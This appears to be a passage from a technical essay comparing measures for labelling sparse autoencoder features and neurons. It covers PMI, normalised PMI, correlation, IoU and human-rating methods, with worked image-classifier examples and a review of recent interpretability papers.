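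A minimum count would remove most of these labels. If the 5,000 labels each applied to two images, we would expect the feature to fire on both images for only about 0.5 labels. With three images each, we would expect it to fire on all three for 0.005 labels. More data also helps remove labels that score well by chance, but not narrow labels that really do have a higher firing rate, such as "dalmatian".

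Normalised PMI, which divides PMI by −log₂ p(E and H), corrects for both kinds of rarity without a cut-off. In this example, a label that applies to one image scores at most 6.64 ÷ 13.29 = 0.50, while "dog" scores 6.32 ÷ 6.97 = 0.91. The correction is weaker for features that rarely fire. If a feature fired on only two of the 10,000 images, a label that applied to only one of those two would score 0.92. If it fired on only one image, every label unique to that image would score 1, the maximum.

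Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used normalised PMI to find pairs of features that tend to be active in the same documents. They wanted surprising connections, so they kept high-scoring pairs whose labels had different meanings. A score that can pick out a rare but strong connection is useful for this kind of search. To test the method, they mixed ten artificial texts, some of them in Croatian with many emojis, with 990 ordinary ones. The method found the planted connections, whereas a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time.

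The score can also be high by coincidence. Suppose 1,000 features were each active in only one of 5,000 documents, chosen at random. About 100 of their 499,500 pairs would share a document by chance and get a perfect score. Jiang and colleagues addressed false connections by asking a language model which documents really contained each of the two concepts and then recalculating the score.

The same paper uses a different measure to compare datasets. For each feature, it subtracts the share of documents in the second dataset that activate the feature from the share in the first. If we treat "comes from the first dataset" as the content, this is the likelihood difference. Unlike normalised PMI, it favours features that are active in many documents, which is useful for finding the main differences between two large collections.

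### Scores that compare firing with known categories

Other recent methods also compare a feature's firing on two sets of examples. Mahran and Simbeck, who labelled features in a model trained on nineteenth-century novels, calculated the likelihood difference for each feature and concept. They ranked the concepts for each feature and kept at most two, a primary label and, if the connection was strong enough, a secondary one. Allowing a second label avoids some forced choices between concepts, but if a feature were labelled both "dalmatian" and "dog", we still would not know which it stood for.

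*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores each feature by the average mutual information between its firing and which of two datasets an example comes from. It treats the two datasets as equally probable. This assumption considerably changes the result for our image feature when one dataset contains the images with a given content and the other contains the images without it.

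| Average mutual information (bits) | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the original base rates | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| With both datasets equally probable | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

"Dalmatian" moves from last to first because the assumption removes the penalty for being rare. This is not a fault when the score is used to choose which feature best separates two fixed datasets, because that task does not compare contents with different base rates. It would be a fault if somebody used the same score to label features.

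In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of data points and show that finding a neuron for a concept and finding a concept for a neuron can give different answers. For example, the feature that fires on only five images, all of dogs, beat our original feature as a dog detector on all three main measures. But if those five images showed the only poodles in the collection, its best label would be "poodle".

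### Mutual information between features and words

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted labels that describe what a text is about. They found that methods based on the passages that activate a feature most often produced labels for superficial patterns, such as repetition of the word "again". They argue that this happens because a text has one topic but many such patterns. Their own method describes each feature with ten words from a fixed vocabulary, chosen to maximise the sum of

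p(word|feature) × log p(feature|word).

They estimate both probabilities from how closely a word's vector in the language model lines up with the feature's direction. The first probability compares the word with all other words, and the second compares the feature with all other features. The second serves as a base rate, because it is low for a word that lines up with every feature. Used alone, the second probability would rank words for one feature in the same order as PMI, because it corresponds to the firing rate.

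The formula as printed has a flaw, however. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a word with almost no connection to the feature scores close to 0, nearly the best possible score. In the image example, "dog" would score 0.80 × log₂ 0.80 = −0.26. If 100 images showed boats and the feature fired on one of them, "boat" would score 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 = −0.07 and rank above "dog", although the firing makes a boat ten times less probable. Dividing the probability inside the logarithm by the feature's overall firing rate would fix this. The score would then be the posterior multiplied by PMI, which is 2.4 for "dog", 1.7 for "animal", 0.3 for "dalmatian" and slightly below 0 for "boat". The words in the paper's examples are mostly related to one another, so the ranking presumably avoided this problem.

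They tested the method on 65,536 features from the language model Mistral-7B. Among features that were active in their validation data, a language model judged 67% of the explanations successful, against 59% for an older method that lists the most strongly activating passages. The judge checked whether the words fitted a summary that a language model had written from those same words. A high score therefore shows that the words belong together, but they could still be the wrong label.

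Better evidence comes from using the labels. The researchers kept features with safety-related labels switched on while the model faced prompts designed to make it give harmful answers. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 81.6% to 73.2%, compared with 83.0% when they picked the features using labels from the older method. This suggests that the new labels were better for finding features that influence what the model writes, which is different from describing what activates them.

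### Labels that language models write

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the dominant approach as showing a language model the examples that activate a feature most strongly and asking what they have in common. This method uses no explicit score, but the examples supply only the posterior. All 100 images on which our feature fires are photographs, 98 show animals and 80 show dogs. Only the language model's general knowledge can keep it from answering "photograph", so the correction for the base rate comes from the model and is unmeasured. Liu and Deng complain that the resulting descriptions are often broad summaries, and cite a finding that giving the language model more context can make them vaguer. We would expect both if the correction is too small, though a feature with no simple meaning would also lead to a vague description.

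Jiang and colleagues show the language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. On average, ten images of each kind from our example would contain the following.

| | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Among ten on which the feature fires | 1.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| Among ten on which it does not fire | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Gap | 1.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

Someone who chose the label with the largest gap would be using the difference measure. The gap is ten times p(H|E) − p(H|not-E), and this difference equals [p(H|E) − p(H)] / [1 − p(E)]. The denominator is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Balancing the examples by whether the content is present would favour the likelihood ratio instead. A language model probably doesn't count in this way, but the examples it sees contain no better information about grain.

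The difference measure favours broad labels when a feature fires rarely, as features from sparse autoencoders usually do. If we add the 9,000 images without animals, only about one in five sets of ten non-firing examples will include an animal, and the average gap becomes 9.6 for "animal" and 8.0 for "dog". Choosing non-firing examples that resemble the firing ones, such as pictures of cats, would give the language model evidence for "dog" over "animal".

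### Labels from a network's weights

Liu and Deng propose a method that needs no examples. One part takes the direction that a feature adds to the network's activations and calculates how much this raises the score, or logit, of each possible next token. The tokens with the largest increases serve as the label. For one feature in the language model Gemma-2-9B, these tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

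This method has no base rates in it, but it has a measure built in. A language model turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If a feature raises a token's logit by Δ, then

new probability = old probability × e^Δ / Z,

where Z is the same for every token. The token with the largest increase in its logit is therefore also the one with the largest ratio of new to old probability. Apart from complications in how a network rescales its activations, ranking tokens by logits is ranking them by the ratio measure, and it shares that measure's indifference to whether a token was likely in the first place. When Bricken and colleagues plotted these increases for their own features, they left out tokens that were extremely rare or never used.

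Liu and Deng accept a label only if the top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens account for most of the effect. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models met both conditions. To check that the labels describe a real effect, they switched off some of these features and measured the change in the logit of the top token. The change was larger than for a comparable feature without a clear label in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

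Another part of the method finds the input tokens that make a feature active. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the early layers had clear labels for these input tokens, but almost none had clear labels for the tokens they make more probable. In the late layers it was the other way round. One kind of label describes an event before the feature fires and the other an event after, so a researcher has to decide which event counts as the feature's content before using any measure to rank the candidates.

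## Testing the scores on neurons whose concept is known

Some neurons, such as the final-layer neurons used to test CLIP-Dissect, have a known concept because researchers trained them to detect it. For a neuron trained to detect dalmatians, a good score should rate the label "dalmatian" above "dog" and "zebra". Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known concepts to compare 18 metrics for scoring labels. Several of these metrics rank labels in the same order as measures of probability raising, although the study did not set out to compare those measures.

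### Translating the metrics

Their framework covers 19 methods of evaluating labels. Almost all compare two lists, one of how strongly the neuron responds to each input and one of whether the concept is present in it. The metric is the formula that compares the lists. Methods also differ in which inputs they use, who or what decides whether the concept is present, and whether they analyze whole inputs or single pixels or words.

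Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. Their "recall" is therefore the posterior, p(H|E), the share of firings in which the concept is present. Their "precision" is the firing rate, p(E|H), the share of inputs with the concept on which the neuron fires. Researchers who treat the neuron as a detector of the concept swap the two terms.

For a single feature, precision ranks labels in the same order as PMI, since both depend only on the firing rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: how often the concept is present when the feature fires, and how often it is absent when the feature does not. This gives

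balanced accuracy = 1/2 + [p(H|E) − p(H|not-E)] / 2.

As we saw, the part in square brackets ranks the labels for a single feature in the same order as the difference measure. Inverse balanced accuracy swaps the roles of feature and concept. It is the accuracy on balanced data that we calculated earlier, so it ranks labels in the same order as the likelihood difference.

Correlation is also closely related to the difference measure. When the feature either fires or does not, and the concept is either present or absent,

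correlation = [p(H|E) − p(H)] / √(p(H) × [1 − p(H)]) × √(p(E) / [1 − p(E)]).

The last factor is the same for every label, so for one feature, correlation is proportional to the difference measure divided by the concept's standard deviation, which is small for rare concepts. When the feature raises the concept's probability, this quotient equals √(Z × (ratio − 1)). Correlation is therefore a compromise between Z, which tends to favour broad labels, and the ratio, which tends to favour narrow ones.

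Three other metrics combine the posterior and the firing rate. F1 is their harmonic mean, and cosine similarity is their geometric mean when both lists contain only ones and zeros. Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score that Network Dissection uses, always ranks labels in the same order as F1. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision and recall over every cut-off for counting the concept as present.

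For our feature that fires on 100 of 1,000 images, the metrics give these scores.

| Metric | Ranks labels for one feature like | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Posterior | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Precision | Ratio and PMI | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy | Difference | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Likelihood difference | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
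| Correlation | Difference ÷ standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| F1 | IoU | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| IoU | F1 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Cosine similarity | Posterior × firing rate | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| AUPRC | None of the others | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

IoU and F1 do not measure probability raising. Suppose 900 of the images are in colour, and the feature fires on 90 of them. Its firing leaves the probability of colour at 0.90, so the difference, PMI and correlation are all 0. But "in colour" has an IoU of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18, about the same as "dalmatian", which the firing makes ten times as probable. This matters little for labels with high scores. The posterior is never lower than the IoU, so the firing must have raised the probability of any label whose IoU is above its base rate.

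### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues proposed two tests that a reliable metric should pass. Each test changes which inputs are labelled with the correct concept, and the score should fall as a result. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a concept that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds the label to other inputs at random until twice as many have it, which imitates a concept that is too general.

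They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a score as falling only if it dropped by more than 0.001. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of neurons. They ran a theoretical version of the tests on simulated neurons that match a concept exactly and fire on between 0.01% and about half of the inputs. They also tested real neurons in eight settings, covering image classifiers, bird-attribute detectors and the language model GPT-2. The table gives the share of cases in which the score fell.

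| Metric | Missing labels, simulated | Missing labels, real | Extra labels, simulated | Extra labels, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 100% | 98.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 0% | 45.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 100% | 98.7% | 60% | 53.7% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 60% | 64.2% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Weighted PMI | 100% | 95.9% | 100% | 58.8% |
| Correlation | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
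| Cosine similarity | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 100% | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 100% | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 100% | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% |

Only the last five metrics pass. Recall fails because adding labels can never reduce the share of firings that have the label. Precision fails because a random half of the dalmatians has, on average, the same firing rate as all of them, so on real neurons the precision score falls by chance about half the time.

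We can apply the same tests to the measures from confirmation theory. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of inputs and matches its concept exactly.

| Measure | Correct label | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.98 |
| Ratio | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Likelihood ratio | Infinite | 199 | Infinite |
| Z | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Normalised PMI | 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
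| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The ratio cannot detect the missing labels, and neither the likelihood ratio nor Z can detect the extra ones. Normalised PMI, which Oikarinen and colleagues did not include, detects both.

Oikarinen and colleagues call weighted PMI borderline. If we estimate its probabilities by counting, removing half the labels lowers the score by 1 − λ bits and doubling them lowers it by λ bits, so any λ between 0 and 1 gives the correct label the highest score. Their version multiplies probabilities across inputs, as CLIP-Dissect does, so a single missing label lowers the score sharply whatever λ is, but the penalty for extra labels still depends on λ. On real neurons the metric passed the extra-labels test in some settings and scored 0% in others. They attribute the 0% scores to values of λ that were too small, and recommend against the metric because the right λ is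 hard to choose in practice.

### Why the difference measure hardly penalises broad labels

Balanced accuracy, which stands in for the difference measure, passes the simulated extra-labels test for common features and fails it for rare ones. If a feature fires on a share p(E) of inputs and matches its concept exactly, the correct label has a difference score of 1 − p(E). A label that covers twice as many inputs still has a posterior of 1, but its base rate is 2p(E), so it scores 1 − 2p(E). The broader label therefore scores only p(E) lower, which is a small gap when the feature is rare.

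For a feature that fires on a tenth of inputs, doubling the breadth of the label lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.80. Features from sparse autoencoders usually fire far less often. A perfect version of the Arabic-script feature, firing on 0.13% of tokens, would score 0.9987 with the correct label, 0.9974 with a label twice as broad, and 0.987 with a label ten times as broad. IoU for the same three labels would be 1, 0.5 and 0.1, however rare the feature was.

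Balanced accuracy therefore passes or fails depending on how large a fall in score the test requires. Oikarinen and colleagues varied this threshold for the final-layer neurons of one image classifier. With a threshold of 0.0001, balanced accuracy detected the extra labels for 99.8% of neurons. This dropped to 23.1% at 0.001 and 3.8% at 0.01. So the correct label nearly always scores higher on the difference measure than a random extension of it, but often by very little. Even at the lowest threshold, precision detects missing labels for only about half of these neurons.

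A real broad label can easily overcome a small lead, because it is harder to reject than a random one. Doubling "dog" at random adds pictures of boats and kitchens, on which a dog feature doesn't fire, whereas replacing "dog" with "animal" adds wolves and cats, on which it sometimes does. The broader label gets a higher difference score if the feature fires on the added inputs at more than its overall rate. For a feature that fires on one input in a thousand, slightly more than one firing per thousand added inputs is enough.

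Oikarinen and colleagues also ran the test with broader categories from the WordNet dictionary, and describe the results as essentially identical to those for random labels. This is true of the metrics that passed, but the share of neurons for which balanced accuracy fell by more than the threshold rose from 0% with random labels to 64.5% with WordNet categories. Part of the reason is probably that many of the WordNet categories contain several classes. Each class covers 0.1% of the images, so doubling a label's size lowers balanced accuracy by only about 0.0005, which is below the threshold, while adding several classes lowers it more. For the other 35.5% of neurons, the broader label scored higher than the correct one or at most 0.001 lower.

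### Results on neurons with known concepts

In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. Their summary figure is 1 if every correct pairing outscores every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random guessing. Averaged over ten settings, correlation had the highest figure (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), and F1 and IoU (both 0.814). Recall scored 0.672.

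The experiment also compares PMI with the difference measure, although the paper does not present it that way. Because the yes-or-no metrics counted every neuron as active on the same percentage of inputs in each setting, precision ranks all the pairings as PMI does, and balanced accuracy ranks them as the difference measure does. Their averages are almost equal, at 0.804 and 0.798, but there are large differences between settings.

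| Metric | 1,000 image classes | Classes and broader groups | Bird attributes | Words in GPT-2 small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall (posterior) | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.396 | 0.975 |
| Balanced accuracy (difference) | 0.999 | 0.746 | 0.717 | 0.984 |
| Precision (PMI) | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.680 | 0.966 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.639 | 0.957 |
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.888 | 0.992 |

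In the first column, every label is an image class, and every class covers the same number of images. As we saw earlier, measures of probability raising must agree when base rates are equal, and the first four rows are identical to four decimal places. We therefore can't use this setting to determine which measure is best.

The second column adds 400 neurons for broader groups of classes, along with the groups' names as candidate labels, so the test now also depends on whether the correct label scores higher than broader or narrower ones. Recall's performance falls sharply, because for every neuron that detects a kind of animal, a broad label such as "animal" has as high a posterior as the correct label. PMI does clearly better than the difference measure here, as we would expect if the difference measure scores broad labels too highly. The difference measure does better for bird attributes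 (such as wing colour) and for words. GPT-2's output neurons each predict one word or word fragment. These don't overlap but do vary in frequency, so PMI may do worse on them because it favours rare contents.

Correlation beats the other four metrics in every column, but we can't credit this to its formula alone. It uses the strength of each activation, while the other four count a neuron only as active or inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues think this loss of information is why those metrics did somewhat worse.

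### What counts as the right label

The simulated tests assume that the correct label matches the neuron's firing exactly. A metric that passes them therefore meets the exact-match requirement discussed earlier, and is open to the same objection, that a neuron labelled this way can never be wrong. The tests can't show which label is right for a neuron whose firing matches none of the candidate labels exactly.

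Two of the eight sets of real neurons came from the hidden layers of image classifiers, where nobody knew the correct labels. For these neurons, Oikarinen and colleagues treated the label with the highest IoU as correct, so they tested IoU partly against labels they had chosen using IoU.

Output neurons provide a more independent standard. A neuron trained to recognise dalmatians is a dalmatian neuron even if it sometimes fires on other spotted dogs, because its training determines what it is for. This resembles the view that an alarm call is about eagles because of what such calls did for earlier monkeys. But output neurons are unusually easy to label, because the network is trained to make them fire on the right inputs. Hidden neurons have no training target of their own, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that they may differ systematically from output neurons.

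They also describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes both, but when they added 1 to every activation of their bird-attribute neurons, its score for matching neurons to labels fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The shift makes no functional difference, since the next layer can compensate for it. Correlation subtracts the average activation first, so its score did not change.

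A score also depends on the inputs used to calculate it. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features of the language model Gemma-3-27B whose published labels describe a meaning, such as a topic. Each feature fired on an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which suggests that it responds to meaning and not just wording. But the features failed to fire on Serbian versions of the sentences up to four times as often as on English rewordings. They also missed Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as the same text in Latin script. Karne acknowledges that some of the gap with English comes from selecting features that fired on the English originals, but this does not affect the comparison between the two scripts. A label can therefore score well on English text and still describe something broader than the feature detects.

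### Choosing which inputs to score

Because checking every input takes a lot of work, many researchers score a label on a sample in which half the inputs strongly activate the neuron and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues found that even correlation fails the extra-labels test when calculated this way, with 25 inputs of each kind. If a concept covers 0.1% of inputs, doubling its labels has only about a 2.5% chance of affecting any of the 25 random inputs, so the score usually stays the same. In their simulations, correlation detected the extra labels 2.7% of the time.

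Better negative examples can fix this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model writes a label for a feature, and another uses the label to predict whether the feature fires on a given text. The standard test uses up to 50 texts on which the feature fires and 50 random negative examples, on which it does not. A harder version takes its negative examples from texts on which a similar feature fires.

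The choice of negative examples could change which concept scores higher, as it does in the 10,000-image version of our example. With random negative examples, "animal" has a balanced accuracy of 0.98 and "dog" 0.90. If all the negative examples show animals instead, "animal" falls to 0.49 and "dog" only to 0.85.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates the positive examples instead. It uses a text-to-image model to draw pictures from the label, then compares the neuron's response to these with its response to a fixed set of ordinary photographs. The first score is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. The second is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, divided by the standard deviation for the photographs.

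The photographs are the same for every label, so if a feature either fires or does not, both scores rank labels by firing rate, as PMI does. CoSy would then prefer "dalmatian" to "dog" for our feature, if the feature responds to generated pictures as it does to real ones. Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons, and for one network the first score averaged 0.98 for the correct class and 0.47 for a class chosen at random. But a random class is usually unrelated to the correct one, so this does not test whether the method chooses a label at the right level of generality.

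Generated pictures are still useful for measuring how often a neuron fires on concepts that are rare or missing in a dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining this rate with a posterior estimated by human raters to get an F1 score.

### Human ratings beyond the strongest activations

In most studies with human raters, the raters have judged whether a label fits the inputs that activate a neuron most. This measures only the posterior, so a label that is too broad can get a perfect score. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead used human ratings to estimate the correlation over a whole dataset.

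Rating all 50,000 images in a dataset for one neuron and one label would cost about $600. The researchers showed raters more of the images that were likely to affect the result and weighted the ratings to correct for this selection. Without this correction, oversampling strong activations causes the problem described above. The researchers also had to allow for mistakes, because raters were wrong about 23% of the time. For a concept present in 50 of the 50,000 images, one rating per image at that error rate would produce about 11,500 false positives. The two techniques together cut the cost to $2.16 per neuron and label.

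They compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. Even the best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2. A yes-or-no label cannot predict how strongly a neuron fires, so even a correct label would usually score below 1, but 0.2 is still low. "Dalmatian" scores 0.30 for our feature, even though nine in ten of the feature's firings are on something other than dalmatians.

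The best method tries to explain the whole range of activations. Two newer methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they concentrate on the strongest activations and so produce labels that are too specific. Although the posterior alone favours broad labels, using only the strongest activations can lead to narrow ones, because the images that activate a neuron most may have something in common that the rest lack. If our feature fired most strongly on dalmatians, a method that used only its top ten images would label it "dalmatian", which has a posterior of 1 among those ten but only 0.10 among all 100 firings.

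A low score doesn't always mean that the label is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that such scores depend on both the quality of the label and how interpretable the feature is. If a feature responds to several unrelated things, no short label will score well.

### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

All the metrics above test whether a label describes the inputs on which a feature fires. Researchers often also want to know how the feature affects the network's output, particularly if they plan to steer the network by increasing the feature's activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) separates three claims that need different tests: that a feature predicts sentiment in a text, that it is useful for steering sentiment, and that it plays a part in the model's own judgement of sentiment.

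*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the feature's inputs and outputs suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which a label based on inputs alone or outputs alone would miss.

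They test labels against both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher for the first five. This is close to a yes-or-no test of probability raising, so "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" would probably all pass for our feature. For the output test, they amplify the feature while the model writes, and do the same for two other features chosen at random. A language model then picks the set of texts that fits the label from the three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

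Labels written from the most strongly activating texts did better on the input test. For neurons in one Llama model, they passed 86% of the time, compared with 71% to 74% for labels written from the tokens that the feature promotes. Labels written from promoted tokens did better on the output test. For one group of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2, they passed 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 49% for labels written from activating texts. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

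Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, also find that a feature's input and output labels often differ. They built an AI agent that writes the two labels separately and revises them after testing. To test an input label, the agent checks whether the feature fires on examples that fit the label and stays inactive on closely related ones that do not, which makes the test sensitive to labels that are too broad. Among features with reliable labels on both sides, 70.7% had input and output labels with different meanings. For example, such a feature might fire on words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely".

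A good input label is therefore weak evidence about steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features whose promoted tokens match the inputs that activate them steer relatively poorly, even when they seem relevant to the intended concept. Features whose promoted tokens match their effect on the model's writing work much better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares whole sparse autoencoders instead of single features. Autoencoders with higher interpretability scores did not gain more from selecting their best features for steering (rank correlation about −0.07).

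The two sides can also agree. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes tests of a driving model on images edited to turn a green light red, or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian. Among the features that responded most to these edits, those whose activation rose more also tended to cause more braking when amplified. Agreement may be easier to find here because a red light, a stop sign and a pedestrian all call for braking, whereas a language model can follow a mention of a cat with almost anything.
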